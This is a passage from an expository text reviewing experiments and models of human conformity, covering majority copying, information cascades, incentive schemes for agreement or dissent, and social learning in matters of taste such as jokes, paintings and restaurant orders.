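Efferson and colleagues used their red and blue technologies to test whether people copy a majority more than in proportion to its size. Of their 70 students in Zürich, 30 were individual learners, who saw what they earned after each choice. The other 40 were social learners, who didn't find out what they had earned until the end. Before each choice, they saw only how many of a group of five individual learners had just chosen each colour.

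The students played six blocks of 25 rounds, and for each block the computer picked which colour was better. The individual learners began each block by choosing about equally between the colours. By the end they chose the better one roughly 30 percentage points more often, so the majority was well worth copying.

Afterwards, 28 of the 40 social learners said they had tended to choose the majority's colour. Boyd and Richerson's model fitted their choices well, with *D* at about 0.38, so they chose a colour about 75 per cent of the time when three of the five individual learners had chosen it, and about 88 per cent when four had. The other 12 hardly responded to the majority. Efferson and colleagues call them mavericks, and in the terms used here they were independent.

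More conformist social learners tended to earn more, but they didn't necessarily know that conforming would raise their earnings. On average the majority was never worse than a coin toss, so someone who liked going along with the group would have earned as much as someone who had worked out that conforming was profitable.

### What makes people copy more

If people treat the majority as evidence, they should copy it more when they are unsure, when a larger share of the others agree, and when the group is larger. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (2011), Morgan, Rendell and colleagues tested these predictions and several others in four experiments with 255 people, nearly all of them students at the University of St Andrews. Participants received £5 for coming and could earn up to £5 more for good performance.

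In the first experiment, participants saw brief pictures of apples at two sites and judged which site was richer. In the second, they judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles. They rated their confidence, saw how 4 to 12 other people had supposedly answered, and then answered again. They were more likely to switch to an opposing majority when they were less confident, which was sensible because their less confident answers were more often wrong. They were also more likely to switch when the majority was more lopsided.

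The number of other people mattered in the first experiment but not in the second, where participants apparently paid attention only to the share of people in the majority. This was a mistake according to the formula for the odds. Splits of 4 to 0 and 8 to 4 should be equally convincing because both have a difference of four, but participants in the second experiment gave more weight to the 4 to 0 split.

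But the formula assumes that you know how reliable the others are. If you don't, unanimity is also a reason to think that people can answer the question. If you consider every level of accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent equally likely and leave your own opinion aside, a majority of 4 to 0 is right with probability 0.97 and a majority of 8 to 4 with probability 0.87. The participants' response to the share was therefore more reasonable than it looks.

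Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) found a clearer effect of group size in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*. They analysed the choices of 74 people in Vancouver who, in groups of 5 to 11, picked the longest of several lines, saw one another's real answers and chose again. Each additional person in the group raised the odds of switching to the majority by 28 per cent when there were two lines, but group size made no detectable difference when there were up to six.

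The number of lines had a large effect of its own. Participants changed their answers a little over 10 per cent of the time with two lines and almost 30 per cent of the time with six. One reason is that more options make a question harder. Another is that agreement is better evidence when there are more wrong answers to choose from. In the earlier case, you favoured one answer and two other people agreed on another. If there are six possible answers instead of two, the chance that the two are right rises from 0.60 to 0.83, because two people who are both wrong would probably have chosen different wrong answers. This assumes that everyone is still right 60 per cent of the time and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that earlier experimenters underestimated conformity by giving people only two options, when daily life often offers more.

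Difficulty has a less straightforward effect. In Morgan and colleagues' third experiment, participants could either study a problem themselves, at a cost, or see for free how one, three or five earlier participants had answered. They chose to see the others' answers more often when they knew the problem was hard. In one of the two tasks, however, a problem counted as "very hard" when many earlier participants had got it wrong, so their answers were also a poorer guide. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes models in which learning from others is least useful for very easy tasks, which you can do yourself, and very difficult ones, which nobody else can do either.

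In *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive online crowds* (2018), Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland studied how uncertainty changes the shape of people's response to others' choices. They had 699 people play three virtual slot machines for 70 rounds, 126 of them alone and the rest in groups. Group members could see how many of the others had chosen each machine in the previous round. The researchers made the task harder by bringing the machines' average payouts closer together.

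The exponent *f* averaged 1.65 in the easiest version, 3.00 in the middle one and 2.67 in the hardest. These estimates are imprecise (in the easiest version, anything from 0.83 to 2.82 is plausible), but *f* tended to rise with uncertainty, while the proportion of people who followed the majority at all fell. Greater uncertainty therefore made people differ more from each other, with some responding strongly to the majority and others ignoring or avoiding it.

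### Do people copy too little?

If the majority is such good evidence, it is puzzling that people don't use it more. Morgan and colleagues found an S-shaped response only when participants saw many other answers and had little confidence in their own. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that participants choosing between two lines had an even chance of choosing one only when about 75 per cent of the others had chosen it. A participant who sees as well as everyone else should switch when eight other people split 5 to 3 against her. If she is still undecided at 6 to 2, she is giving her own judgement as much weight as four other people's.

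One reply is that a weak overall response can hide a conformist response to the group. Morgan and colleagues found that the effect of others' answers was S-shaped once they separated it from the effect of the participant's own opinion. Toyokawa and colleagues also separated the two influences, modelling a person's choice as a weighted average of the influence of the group's choices and that of her own experience. The average weight on the group was only about 0.3.

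For example, suppose that six of ten other players choose machine A, three choose B and one chooses C. With *f* = 3, the group's choices alone would lead you to pick A 89 per cent of the time. If your own experience would lead you to pick it 20 per cent of the time, your overall chance is 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 0.20, or about 41 per cent. You are strongly conformist in how you read the group, but you still usually play another machine. In the same way, Muthukrishna and colleagues could classify 97 per cent of their participants as conformist learners in the experiment with up to six lines, and between 85 and 91 per cent in a second experiment with two. (Each participant made only ten choices with up to six lines, so the curve for any one of them is rough.)

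This explains how people can be both conformist and stubborn, but not why they put so much weight on their own judgement. Morgan and colleagues list several possible reasons. People may distrust what they learn from others or find their own experience more vivid. The tasks may have been easy enough to justify confidence. The stakes were low, and some participants said they enjoyed trying the tasks themselves.

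Efferson and colleagues' mavericks had no good information of their own, so reasons that depend on having it can't explain what they did. They could see what five better-informed people were doing, and by ignoring it they "left money on the table". Intelligence isn't an obvious explanation either. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that people with higher IQ scores changed their answers slightly less often, but the S-shape was most pronounced among the highest and the lowest scorers. IQ was only weakly related to how well people did, so if the cleverest participants were using a subtler strategy, it didn't help them much.

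A better defence of stubbornness is that outside the laboratory you rarely know whether other people have made up their own minds. The participants in St Andrews and Zürich saw answers from people who, as far as they knew, had worked alone. Someone used to hearing people repeat an opinion they got from each other has good reason to discount a majority, and may keep doing so in an experiment where it costs her money.

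Stubborn people also help everyone else. In round 41 of Toyokawa and colleagues' experiment, one of the poor machines became the best of the three without warning. Before the change, larger groups did better than smaller ones and than people playing alone. In simulations using the participants' estimated *f* and weights, large groups in the two harder versions tended to keep choosing the machine that used to be best after the change. In further simulations with a strongly conformist *f* and a much higher weight on the group, large groups settled on good or bad machines almost at random, even before the change. Toyokawa and colleagues think their participants avoided this because they gave the group little weight.

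A different objection is that two experiments, published in 2004 and 2009, found no S-shaped response. Muthukrishna and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't apply to these experiments because the experimenters neither paid people for performance nor asked questions with a right answer. This is fair, but it also means that we can't infer from experiments with lines and slot machines how people respond to a majority in matters of taste.

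### When to follow the minority

On a question with two answers, a majority that is right only 32 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 68 per cent of the time, if you know to choose the opposite answer. The students in Willis and Hollander's study learned to do this with a partner who was usually wrong. Bellamy and colleagues tested whether people can also do it when they have to work out from a description whether the majority's choice is right for them.

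In an experiment in Pune, India, 302 students chose repeatedly between two symbols, @ and %. @ paid more in one version of the game, and % paid more in the other. Sixty-six of the students, the demonstrators, learned by trial and error which symbol was better, and about 68 per cent of them had it right by the last round of a block. The other 236 students chose once in each block, without seeing what they had earned. Before choosing, they saw what the six demonstrators in their session had chosen and a message saying whether they were playing the same version as the demonstrators. They also learned whether such messages were correct one, five or nine times in ten.

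When a message is wrong nine times out of ten, a student who reads that her version differs from the demonstrators' should conclude that it is probably the same and follow the majority. The students broadly reasoned this way, following the majority when they were probably playing the same version as the demonstrators and the minority when they probably were not. But they responded less strongly to the majority when they had to reverse an unreliable message, and they did best when they read in a reliable message that the versions were the same.

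This flexibility is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed value of *f*. Muthukrishna and colleagues found no anticonformists among people comparing lines, perhaps because nobody in their experiment had a reason to go against the majority. In Pune, the same students went with the majority or against it, depending on the message.

The students were less logical about messages that were right only half the time. Such messages made the demonstrators' choices useless as evidence, but the students still followed the majority when they read that the versions were the same. When they read that the versions were different, they chose more or less at random.

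About half of the students played a game against nature, and the others played a coordination game with an anonymous partner. The two groups responded to the demonstrators in much the same way, although following a majority whose choices carry no information about which symbol is better makes more sense in the coordination game. A player whose partner can see the same six choices and is likely to follow them has a reason to follow them too.

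## Paying people to agree or to differ, 1994 to 2026

The rules of a coordination game reward players for agreeing. Outside the laboratory, people more often agree to win the good opinion of others, and this happens without anyone making a rule. Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994) showed how concern for esteem can lead people with quite different tastes to behave identically.

### Conforming for the sake of esteem

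People in Bernheim's model care about doing what they like and about their status, which depends on what others infer about their tastes from what they do. Suppose people in a town differ in how modern they like their pictures, on a scale from 0 to 10, and most admire a taste of 5. If everyone hung the picture they liked best, visitors could tell each person's taste from the picture. Someone with a taste of 6 would then benefit from hanging a 5, since she would hardly mind the difference and visitors would think more highly of her. But people with tastes of 4 or 7 might do the same, and visitors would learn to be less impressed by a 5.

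Suppose everyone with a taste between 3 and 7 hangs a 5. If tastes are evenly spread, visitors who see a 5 will guess that the owner's taste is about one point from the ideal. If you hang a 5.5 instead, they will assume that you couldn't put up with a 5 and that your taste is at least two points from the ideal. You therefore lose a lot of esteem for a barely noticeable change of picture, which is why so many people stick to exactly the same standard. People with tastes of 1 or 9 hang something else because they would find a 5 too unpleasant to live with. If people care much less about status than about pleasure, nobody conforms.

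Who pretends to share the ideal depends on how the discomfort of pretending grows. Bernheim assumed that each further step away from your own taste is more uncomfortable than the last, so only people near the ideal pretend. If the first step is the most uncomfortable, the people furthest from the ideal may be the ones who pretend.

Nobody's taste changes in this theory. Bernheim and Exley, in *Understanding conformity*, call such explanations belief mechanisms, as opposed to preference mechanisms, in which other people influence what you like. The townspeople have complied without being converted, and a newcomer who sees all those 5s may wrongly conclude that everyone loves them.

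### What people reveal when they answer in turn

Incentives can also hide what people think about matters of fact. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated Anderson and Holt's experiment, in which participants guess in turn after each has received a private clue, with three different rules for payment:

- **Individual pay.** You earn money if your own guess is right.
- **Majority pay.** Everyone earns money if most of the guesses are right.
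- **Conformity pay.** You earn more for making the same guess as the majority than for being right.

In the earlier example of a cascade, each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right about the airports, and the first two say Madrid. The third privately favours Miami but also says Madrid, which is her best choice under individual pay.

Suppose she is one of 25 people under majority pay, and the other 24 all say what they think. Her answer affects the result only if the others split 12 to 12. Their answers then cancel out, leaving her own opinion as the only evidence, so she should say Miami. If everyone reasons this way, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when people copy as they would under individual pay.

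Under conformity pay, she has even more reason to say Madrid, because what everyone else will say matters most. The second person in line might already have copied the first for the same reason, so 25 identical answers could reveal only one person's opinion.

Hung and Plott's results fit this reasoning. Like Anderson and Holt, they found cascades under individual pay. They found far fewer under majority pay and substantial cascades under conformity pay, which they included because people in some real proceedings have an incentive to make their reports agree with others'.

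### Estimating as a group

Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, compared individual and group pay when people estimated a quantity instead of choosing between two answers. They asked 141 people in 23 groups to find places on a map of London, such as the area where most of the city's Korean residents live. Participants placed a dot on a phone or tablet, saw the map again for five seconds and then placed the dot once more. On some questions, the second view included a star at the average of the group's first answers. Participants earned entry to a prize draw if the final answer was accurate, judged by their own answer under individual pay and by the group's average under group pay.

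Under individual pay, people who had seen the star gave final answers closer to it, and the average of their answers was further from the right place. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability of each effect above 99 per cent. Under group pay, the probabilities were 73 per cent for the answers and 69 per cent for the average, where 50 per cent would mean no evidence either way.

This suggests that individual pay makes people conform more, but doesn't establish it, because an effect can be clear under one scheme and unclear under the other without differing much in size. When Bazazi and colleagues compared the schemes across all the questions, they found only a 76 per cent probability that the spread of answers differed and a 65 per cent probability that group accuracy did.

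It is also unclear why the groups did worse. Bazazi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of diversity, but if everyone moves halfway towards the average, the average stays where it was. The average gets worse only if people move unequally, for example because those who were nearly right move more than those who were badly wrong. Another possibility is that a second look at the map normally helps people improve, and that those who see a star stop thinking.

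Deutsch and Gerard had found that a group reward greatly increased conformity. But in their experiment each member's mistakes counted against the team, so a student who thought the others were probably right could help the team by agreeing with them. When the group's answer is instead a vote or an average, a member who only repeats what the others think contributes nothing.

### Paying more for answers that few people give

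If people copy others because they are paid for being right, one remedy is to pay less for an answer that many others have already given. In *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, Mann (2022) calculated how much less to pay.

Suppose the first person to give a correct answer earns a dollar, and the reward is divided by 1.5 for each later person who gives the same answer. Two people have said Madrid, so a third would earn 44 cents for Madrid if it is correct, or a dollar for Miami if that is correct. If the third person privately favours Miami, she still gives Madrid a 60 per cent chance, so she expects to earn 27 cents from saying Madrid or 40 cents from saying Miami. If she privately favours Madrid, she gives it a 77 per cent chance and expects 34 cents from Madrid or 23 from Miami. Either way, she does best by saying what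 she privately thinks.

The factor is 1.5 because each earlier answer of "Madrid" raises the odds on Madrid by that much, so the two effects cancel. A reward for differing can therefore produce independence rather than anticonformity, even though the others' answers have changed what the third person believes.

If the reward falls too steeply, people become anticonformists. With a factor of 4, the second person should say Miami even if she agrees with the first that it is Madrid, because she expects 31 cents from Miami and only 17 from Madrid. To choose the right factor, the organiser needs to know how hard the question is. But Mann calculated that a wide range of factors would make the majority more accurate than it would be if people were simply paid for being right.

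People can also converge without seeing one another's answers, by relying on the same source of information. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) models people who each follow one of the many factors that determine an outcome, base their prediction on it, and imitate those who earn more.

For example, suppose a company's profits depend on five factors with weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, each equally likely to push profits up or down. Someone who follows the factor with a weight of 3 will be right 81 per cent of the time, more often than someone who follows any other factor. If people earn money just for being right, they all follow that factor, and the group is also right 81 per cent of the time. But whenever that factor misleads them, both factors with a weight of 2 point the right way. Mann and Helbing propose rewarding only people who are right when most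 are wrong. Following one of those two factors would then pay well, so people would spread out across the factors.

They simulated the incentives with up to 10,000 factors. When people earned a fixed amount for being right, almost everyone followed the most important factor. When those who were right shared a fixed prize, much as in a betting market, people ignored nine tenths of the factors, and the group was right about 65 per cent of the time. Assigning equal numbers of people to each factor raised this to about 80 per cent, and rewarding people for being right when most others were wrong raised it to nearly 100.

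This scheme pays out only when the majority is wrong, so the better it works, the less often anyone earns anything. Mann and Helbing kept the average reward constant in their simulations, which made the rare payments very large, but real people might give up before they received one. The scheme also needs a correct answer that eventually becomes known, and Mann and Helbing explicitly exclude questions of taste.

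### A premium for being different

A reward for differing that doesn't depend on being right has more mixed effects. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2025) analysed a model in which people choose in turn between two options, such as recommending an investment or advising against it. They gain from being right and from choosing the option that has been less popular so far. Before choosing, they can pay for a private clue.

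Without the second incentive, people soon stop buying clues, because once earlier choices point clearly enough to one option, another clue wouldn't change their minds. With the premium, each person who follows the crowd makes the other option rarer and hence more attractive. Eventually someone finds the two options almost equally appealing, and a clue is worth buying again because it could change their choice.

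In one of Ivanik and Lukyanov's examples, being right is worth 1, and a clue that is right two times in three costs 0.05. The premium in the table is what you would gain by choosing an option nobody had chosen before.

| Premium | Average number of clues bought | Chance that people end up believing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.11 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.11 to 0.46 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 0.46 to 0.74 | 7 | 11% |
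| above 0.74 | 10.6 | 6% |

Once the premium exceeds about 0.88, some experts start recommending the option they believe is wrong. Their shared belief is still right 94 per cent of the time, but only 89 per cent of their recommendations are right with a premium of 1, and 69 per cent with a premium of 2. Someone who judged the experts by their recommendations would think they knew much less than they do.

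Fast-changing fashions can prevent learning altogether. In another example, the latest choice counts for four fifths of an option's popularity. Only the first person buys a clue. Everyone after her chooses the opposite of the person before, so half of them are wrong. They can see every earlier choice, but those choices reveal no new evidence.

### When the better choice changes

Rewarding agreement is especially risky if the majority's information may go out of date. Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023), in *Conformity and Group Performance*, tested this with 240 university students, who played 100 rounds of a game with two buttons. Each button either won 7 points or lost 5. One won 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, for average gains of 5.8 and 3.4 points. After round 60, the first button's chance of winning fell to 50 per cent and its average gain to 1 point, which made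 the other button the better choice. The students knew that the chances might change, but not when.

Thirty students played alone, and another 30 played alone with a list of all past payoffs on the screen. The remaining 180 played in groups of three, on separate computers. Each pressed a button, the majority's choice became the group's, and all three received the payoff from that button. In half the groups, members of the majority received an extra point, while a dissenter lost two. The table shows how often individuals and groups chose the better button.

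| | Rounds 1 to 60 | Rounds 61 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 63% | 54% |
| Alone, with a list of past payoffs | 70% | 60% |
| Group | 69% | 54% |
| Group with payments for agreement | 79% | 37% |

The payments made groups agree more. Someone dissented in 38 per cent of these groups' decisions, compared with 62 per cent in the other groups. Their ten-point lead before the change could have been due to chance, but their larger fall afterwards was statistically significant. By the last ten rounds, the difference between the two kinds of group was no longer significant.

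These groups got stuck because a student who noticed the change and pressed the other button was 3 points worse off than if she had agreed (losing 2 instead of gaining 1), and the group's choice stayed the same unless someone joined her. Just after the change, a lone dissenter was right more than 60 per cent of the time. Being in the minority at that stage had little effect on whether students switched in the next round in groups without the payments, but a strong effect in groups with them. As a result, the students best placed to correct the group tended to switch back to the majority's choice.

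Toyokawa and colleagues had used simulations to study how groups get stuck after a change. Abofol and colleagues ran an experiment that assigned the payments at random, so it is better evidence that pressure to agree causes groups to get stuck. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the money itself, because the payments also drew students' attention to whether they were in the minority.

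Groups can get stuck in the same way when people's preferences change. *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants' preferences changed over time but the pressure to match the majority remained. Groups kept up the old behaviour even though everyone knew that almost nobody wanted it any more. People in Bernheim's town might go on hanging 5s because they were mistaken about their neighbours' tastes, but that can't explain what these participants did.

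### When fines backfire

Many real fines are too small to make compliance worthwhile for a selfish person. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, studied such a fine in a trust game with 418 participants. An investor could send 0, 4 or 8 units of money to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Investors could ask for at least half of the tripled amount, and nearly always did.

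In some sessions, a trustee who ignored this request paid a fine of 5 units. Honouring the request cost 6 units if the investor had sent 4, and 12 if the investor had sent 8, so it was always cheaper to keep everything and pay the fine.

By itself, the fine had no significant effect on the average return, which was 32 per cent of the tripled amount without it and 36 per cent with it. At low stakes, however, trustees never returned less than half but more than nothing when there was a fine, though they did so about a quarter of the time without one. They returned half or more 66 per cent of the time with the fine and 40 per cent without it, and returned nothing about a third of the time in both conditions.

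Some trustees also read that most earlier participants had returned at least half, and others read that most people thought trustees should do so. Neither message alone raised returns. When Bicchieri and colleagues combined the fine with the message about what people thought right, returns at low stakes were 43 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in sessions with neither fine nor message. But when they combined the fine with the message about what most people did, returns at high stakes were 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent.

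This is surprising if you expect both majorities and punishments to encourage conformity. Bicchieri and colleagues concluded from a follow-up experiment that people doubted whether the message about the majority applied to large transfers, so some trustees may have felt the fine was unjustified. If so, they were probably reacting against the fine rather than the majority, and it would be wrong to call them anticonformists.

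The result needs replication. Bicchieri and colleagues hadn't predicted it, and they were surprised enough to recruit extra participants for the sessions with this message to make sure the findings were robust. But deciding to collect more data after seeing the results can also make a chance finding look significant.

### Learning whom to copy

People don't usually know in advance what they will gain or lose by agreeing, so they may have to learn it from experience. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) argue that people learn from rewards to copy the majority or successful people. Many earlier theorists had treated such strategies as fixed rules. In their account, people learn which features of a social situation, such as what others do or how successful they are, tend to go with rewards, and so follow majorities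 more or less depending on how well this has worked for them.

In six experiments with 1,941 people, participants adjusted whom they learned from according to the rewards they received. Simulated learners that did the same also developed several familiar strategies that the researchers had not built in. This would explain why Willis and Hollander's students came to oppose a partner who was usually wrong. It also suggests that someone who has worked for years in a place where dissent is punished may keep agreeing with the majority after moving to a place where it isn't.

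*Reward is enough for social learning* (2025) briefly states the same argument, but its title is a stronger claim, because people can learn from rewards whom to copy and still have some tendency to copy that they didn't learn this way.

Another possibility is that agreement is a reward in itself, like money or food. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) tested this in two studies with 359 people, who played a gambling game online in groups of three. In each round, participants chose between two shapes, then saw the other two players' choices and how much each shape paid. Both shapes' payoffs came from the same distribution, so the others' choices were no guide to which shape was better.

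After each choice, a background colour appeared behind both shapes. The colour depended on whether the participant had won and how many of the others had agreed. It couldn't help anyone choose a shape. But if agreement is rewarding, people should come to like the colours that accompany it, as they should those that accompany money.

Participants tended to conform. After a shape lost, they were more likely to choose it again if both of the others had also chosen it than if neither had. Yet they didn't come to like the colours that accompanied agreement, or prefer them to those that accompanied disagreement. In the first study, they did find the colours that accompanied winnings more pleasant than before.

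Mauter and Liljeholm also compared formulas for how people learn. The basic one is

new value = old value + *a* × (reward − old value)

where *a* measures how quickly people learn. If agreement is rewarding, it counts as part of the reward, as if the participant had won a little extra money for each person who agreed. A formula in which only money counted as a reward, but people also had a separate tendency to copy, fitted their choices better.

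This is evidence that agreement isn't a strong reward, but a weak one could have gone undetected. Even money had only a small effect on how much people liked the colours. In the second study, half the participants played for charity, and their ratings didn't consistently reflect the money either. Mauter and Liljeholm acknowledge that agreement may be more rewarding when it protects people from ostracism or harassment, which two strangers on a screen can hardly threaten.

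Schultner and colleagues also have to explain why participants copied the others in a game where copying brought no advantage. Perhaps the participants had learned to copy in other situations, where it usually helps, and 120 rounds of gambling were too few to unlearn it.

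## Learning from others in matters of taste, 2000 to 2024

If people copy the majority because it usually benefits them, they should copy it less when choosing a painting than when answering a factual question about airports. The majority's choice is just a hint about which painting a person will like, because people's tastes overlap only partly.

### What other people's tastes tell you about yours

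Suppose that one of two paintings is more popular than the other, and that each person, including you, has a 60 per cent chance of preferring it. You haven't seen either painting and don't know which is the popular one. You and a stranger have the same favourite if you both prefer the popular painting or both prefer the other. If *p* is the chance that a person prefers the popular one, the chance that the two of you agree is

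p² + (1 − p)²

With *p* = 0.6 this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so copying the stranger is hardly better than tossing a coin. If tastes are much more alike and *p* = 0.9, it rises to 0.82.

On a question of fact, copying someone who is right 60 per cent of the time makes you right 60 per cent of the time. Copying a stranger's choice of painting is less likely to get you the one you prefer, because either of you might have unusual taste.

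Asking more people also helps less in matters of taste than in matters of fact. Suppose that four strangers out of five say Madrid, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that you have no opinion of your own. Madrid is then correct with probability 0.77. If four of the five prefer the van Gogh, the van Gogh is the popular painting with the same probability. But you have only a 60 per cent chance of sharing the popular taste, so the chance that you will prefer the van Gogh is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4, or about 0.55, and it can't exceed 0.60 however many strangers you ask.

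This assumes you know how widely people share tastes. If you don't, a lopsided majority is also evidence that they share them widely. If 900 out of 1,000 people prefer the van Gogh, the probability that you will prefer it is about 0.9, unless you know your taste is unusual. On a question of fact, if 600 out of 1,000 people independently gave the same answer, you could be almost certain it was right, as long as people are right more often than not.

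People also often know their own taste directly, so they have less to learn from others. Suppose you can see both paintings, you lean towards the Renoir, and your first impressions are right about what you will like four times in five. Your impression favours the Renoir by 4 to 1, while the five strangers' choices favour the van Gogh by only about 1.2 to 1. Other people's choices are more useful when you can't try the options first, as with a film or a restaurant.

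### Whose taste to follow

If tastes differ, you might do better by following people who share yours. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2018), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, tested this with website users' ratings of how funny 100 jokes were. They took 14,000 people who had rated every joke and divided them at random into communities of 250.

In the simulations, each person had "experienced" between 5 and 75 of the jokes, and could compare their ratings of these with those of the rest of the community. The task was to predict which of two other jokes the person would find funnier, using only the others' opinions of them. Copying the preference of one person picked at random was right 54 per cent of the time. The formula above gives the same figure when *p* is about 0.64, so people agree about jokes roughly as much as they do about paintings in the example.

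The table shows the main strategies that Analytis and colleagues compared. They measured similarity by the correlation between two people's past ratings.

| Strategy | Whose ratings to use | Who did best with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd | Everyone's, equally | Beginners, and people with very mainstream taste |
| Similar crowd | Those of everyone at least minimally similar to you | Beginners with fairly mainstream taste |
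| Weighted crowd | Everyone's, with more weight on similar people | Experienced people who are much more similar to some than to others |
| Clique | Those of the ten most similar people | People with unusual taste, and many experienced people |
| Doppelgänger | Those of the single most similar person | Almost nobody |

For people who had rated only five jokes, following the whole crowd or the similar crowd worked best more than four fifths of the time. After about 15 jokes, the clique and the weighted crowd both did better than the whole crowd. By 75 jokes, following the whole crowd or the similar crowd was still best for only a tenth of people.

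Following your closest match works badly when you have little experience, because you can't tell who that is. If you compare verdicts on five jokes, funny or not funny, with 249 people who answer at random, about eight will agree with you on all five by luck. Averaging several people's ratings reduces the effect of such false matches. Even with 75 jokes to compare, the best clique had about 30 members.

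How mainstream a person's taste was mattered at least as much as experience. The whole crowd correctly predicted more than 70 per cent of the choices of people with the most mainstream taste, but fewer than half of the choices of people whose taste was opposed to the average. Those people would have done better to choose the joke the crowd liked less, and better still to follow a few people with similar taste.

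These simulations show which strategies would work but not which ones people use. They also assume you know something about the other people's past preferences. If you see only that four strangers chose the van Gogh, you can't tell which of them share your taste, so you have to guess whether strangers in general do.

### When other people want something different

In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) modelled how people might have evolved to conform or not ("facultative" conformity) depending on information about similarity. In the model, people observe what a group has chosen and receive an imperfect sign, such as a shared dialect, of whether the same choice would be best for them.

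Suppose the same choice is best for you and the group 75 per cent of the time, and the sign is correct 70 per cent of the time. If the sign indicates that you are similar to the group, the chance that the same choice is best rises to 88 per cent. If it indicates that you are different, the chance falls only to 56 per cent, so the majority is still a slightly better guide than the minority. In the model, people often evolved to follow the majority strongly when they seemed similar to the group, but to follow the minority weakly or not at all when they seemed different.

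To test whether people behave this way, Efferson and colleagues had participants in Lausanne choose between two urns, one with three red balls and one blue, the other with three blue and one red. Five demonstrators earned points for drawing one colour, say red, and could learn by trial and error which urn was better. The 76 social learners saw only which urns the demonstrators had ended up choosing. Some of them also earned points for red, but others earned points for blue, as if they had the opposite taste.

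When social learners knew whether they wanted the same colour as the demonstrators or the other one, they followed the majority in the first case and the minority in the second. They did both about equally strongly, contrary to the asymmetry in the model. But both cases were equally common and the information was always correct, so responding equally strongly was the best way to earn money. Like Bellamy and colleagues' students in Pune, the social learners could go against a majority when they had reason to, but the experiment shows little about what people tend to do when they are less sure.

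A second experiment did not tell its 87 social learners whether they wanted the same colour as the demonstrators. Forty-three knew that they were equally likely to want the same colour or a different one, which made the demonstrators' choices useless to them. Eight of the 43 always followed the majority, two strongly tended to follow the minority, and nearly all the rest showed no consistent response. The other 44 knew that both cases occurred, but not how often. Only three of them always followed the majority, and only one always followed the minority.

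Most people, then, don't seem to assume that a group wants what they want. But they might still consider strangers' tastes outside the laboratory, where tastes usually overlap at least a little. Social learners who knew only that there were two cases may sensibly have guessed that the cases were equally common.

### Taking advice with a grain of salt

Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, studied people who want similar but not identical things. This is more common than the situation in the urn experiments, where other people wanted either exactly the same thing as you or exactly the opposite. Participants played an online game in groups of four, as scientists collecting salt from alien oceans. Each ocean was a grid of 121 squares, and each player had 14 clicks to collect as much salt as possible.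 Each player looked for a different salt, but the salts tended to be plentiful in the same regions, with a correlation of about 0.6 between any two players' grids.

Players could see where the others had clicked and how much they had found. Copying someone's best square exactly was usually a mistake, but searching near it was a good idea. The 128 players in the first experiment searched closer to others who had just found a lot of salt, and were especially likely to try a neighbouring square. In the formula that best described their choices, other people's results counted as real but unreliable evidence about a player's own grid.

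Some of this clustering would have happened anyway, because people exploring similar oceans end up in similar places. Another experiment with 132 players therefore included rounds in which they couldn't see one another, and most of the clustering persisted. But when players could see one another, they searched closer to successful teammates and collected more salt, so they did learn something from each other.

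Players could have learned more from each other's results. Witt and colleagues simulated evolution to find how much unreliability players should assume in other people's results. The best value on their scale was about 3.3, but players in the first experiment behaved as if it were about 12.6. Those who gave more weight to others' results tended to do better. Players did respond to how much their interests overlapped. When the experimenters lowered the correlation to 0.1 for another 156 players, a formula that ignored others' results described their choices best.

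People similarly underused the majority's answers on questions of fact. But salt is only a stand-in for taste. Players could see exactly how much salt everyone had found, while a gallery visitor sees only what others choose and has to guess how much they like it.

### Ordering something else

Weak evidence gives people a reason to pay little attention to the majority, but usually not a reason to avoid it. In some matters of taste, people still avoid what others have chosen, even when this leaves them less satisfied.

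Ariely and Levav (2000), in *Sequential Choice in Group Settings*, first studied lunch orders at a Chinese restaurant in Durham, North Carolina. They collected the order slips of 814 tables, where 2,202 people had chosen among 25 individually portioned dishes. They then used a computer to randomly reassign the same orders to tables 100 times, and compared the variety at the real and simulated tables. At tables for two, about 15 of the 428 pairs ordered the same dish, when about 25 would have done so by chance. The difference is small but hard to attribute to luck, since the real tables had more variety overall than in any of the 100 simulations.

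The slips don't show whether diners changed their orders because of their companions. To find out, Ariely and Levav posed as waiters at a local brewery and offered free samples of four beers to 100 tables. People at half the tables ordered aloud, one after another, while those at the other half marked their choices privately.

Groups that ordered aloud chose more varied beers than groups that ordered privately. They averaged 0.84, compared with 0.46, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same beer) to 1 (everyone has a different one). They also enjoyed their beer less, rating it 6.8 out of 10 compared with 7.75, and 38 per cent wished they had ordered something else, compared with 12 per cent. The first person in each group to order was about as satisfied as people who ordered privately, but 48 per cent of those who ordered later regretted their choice.

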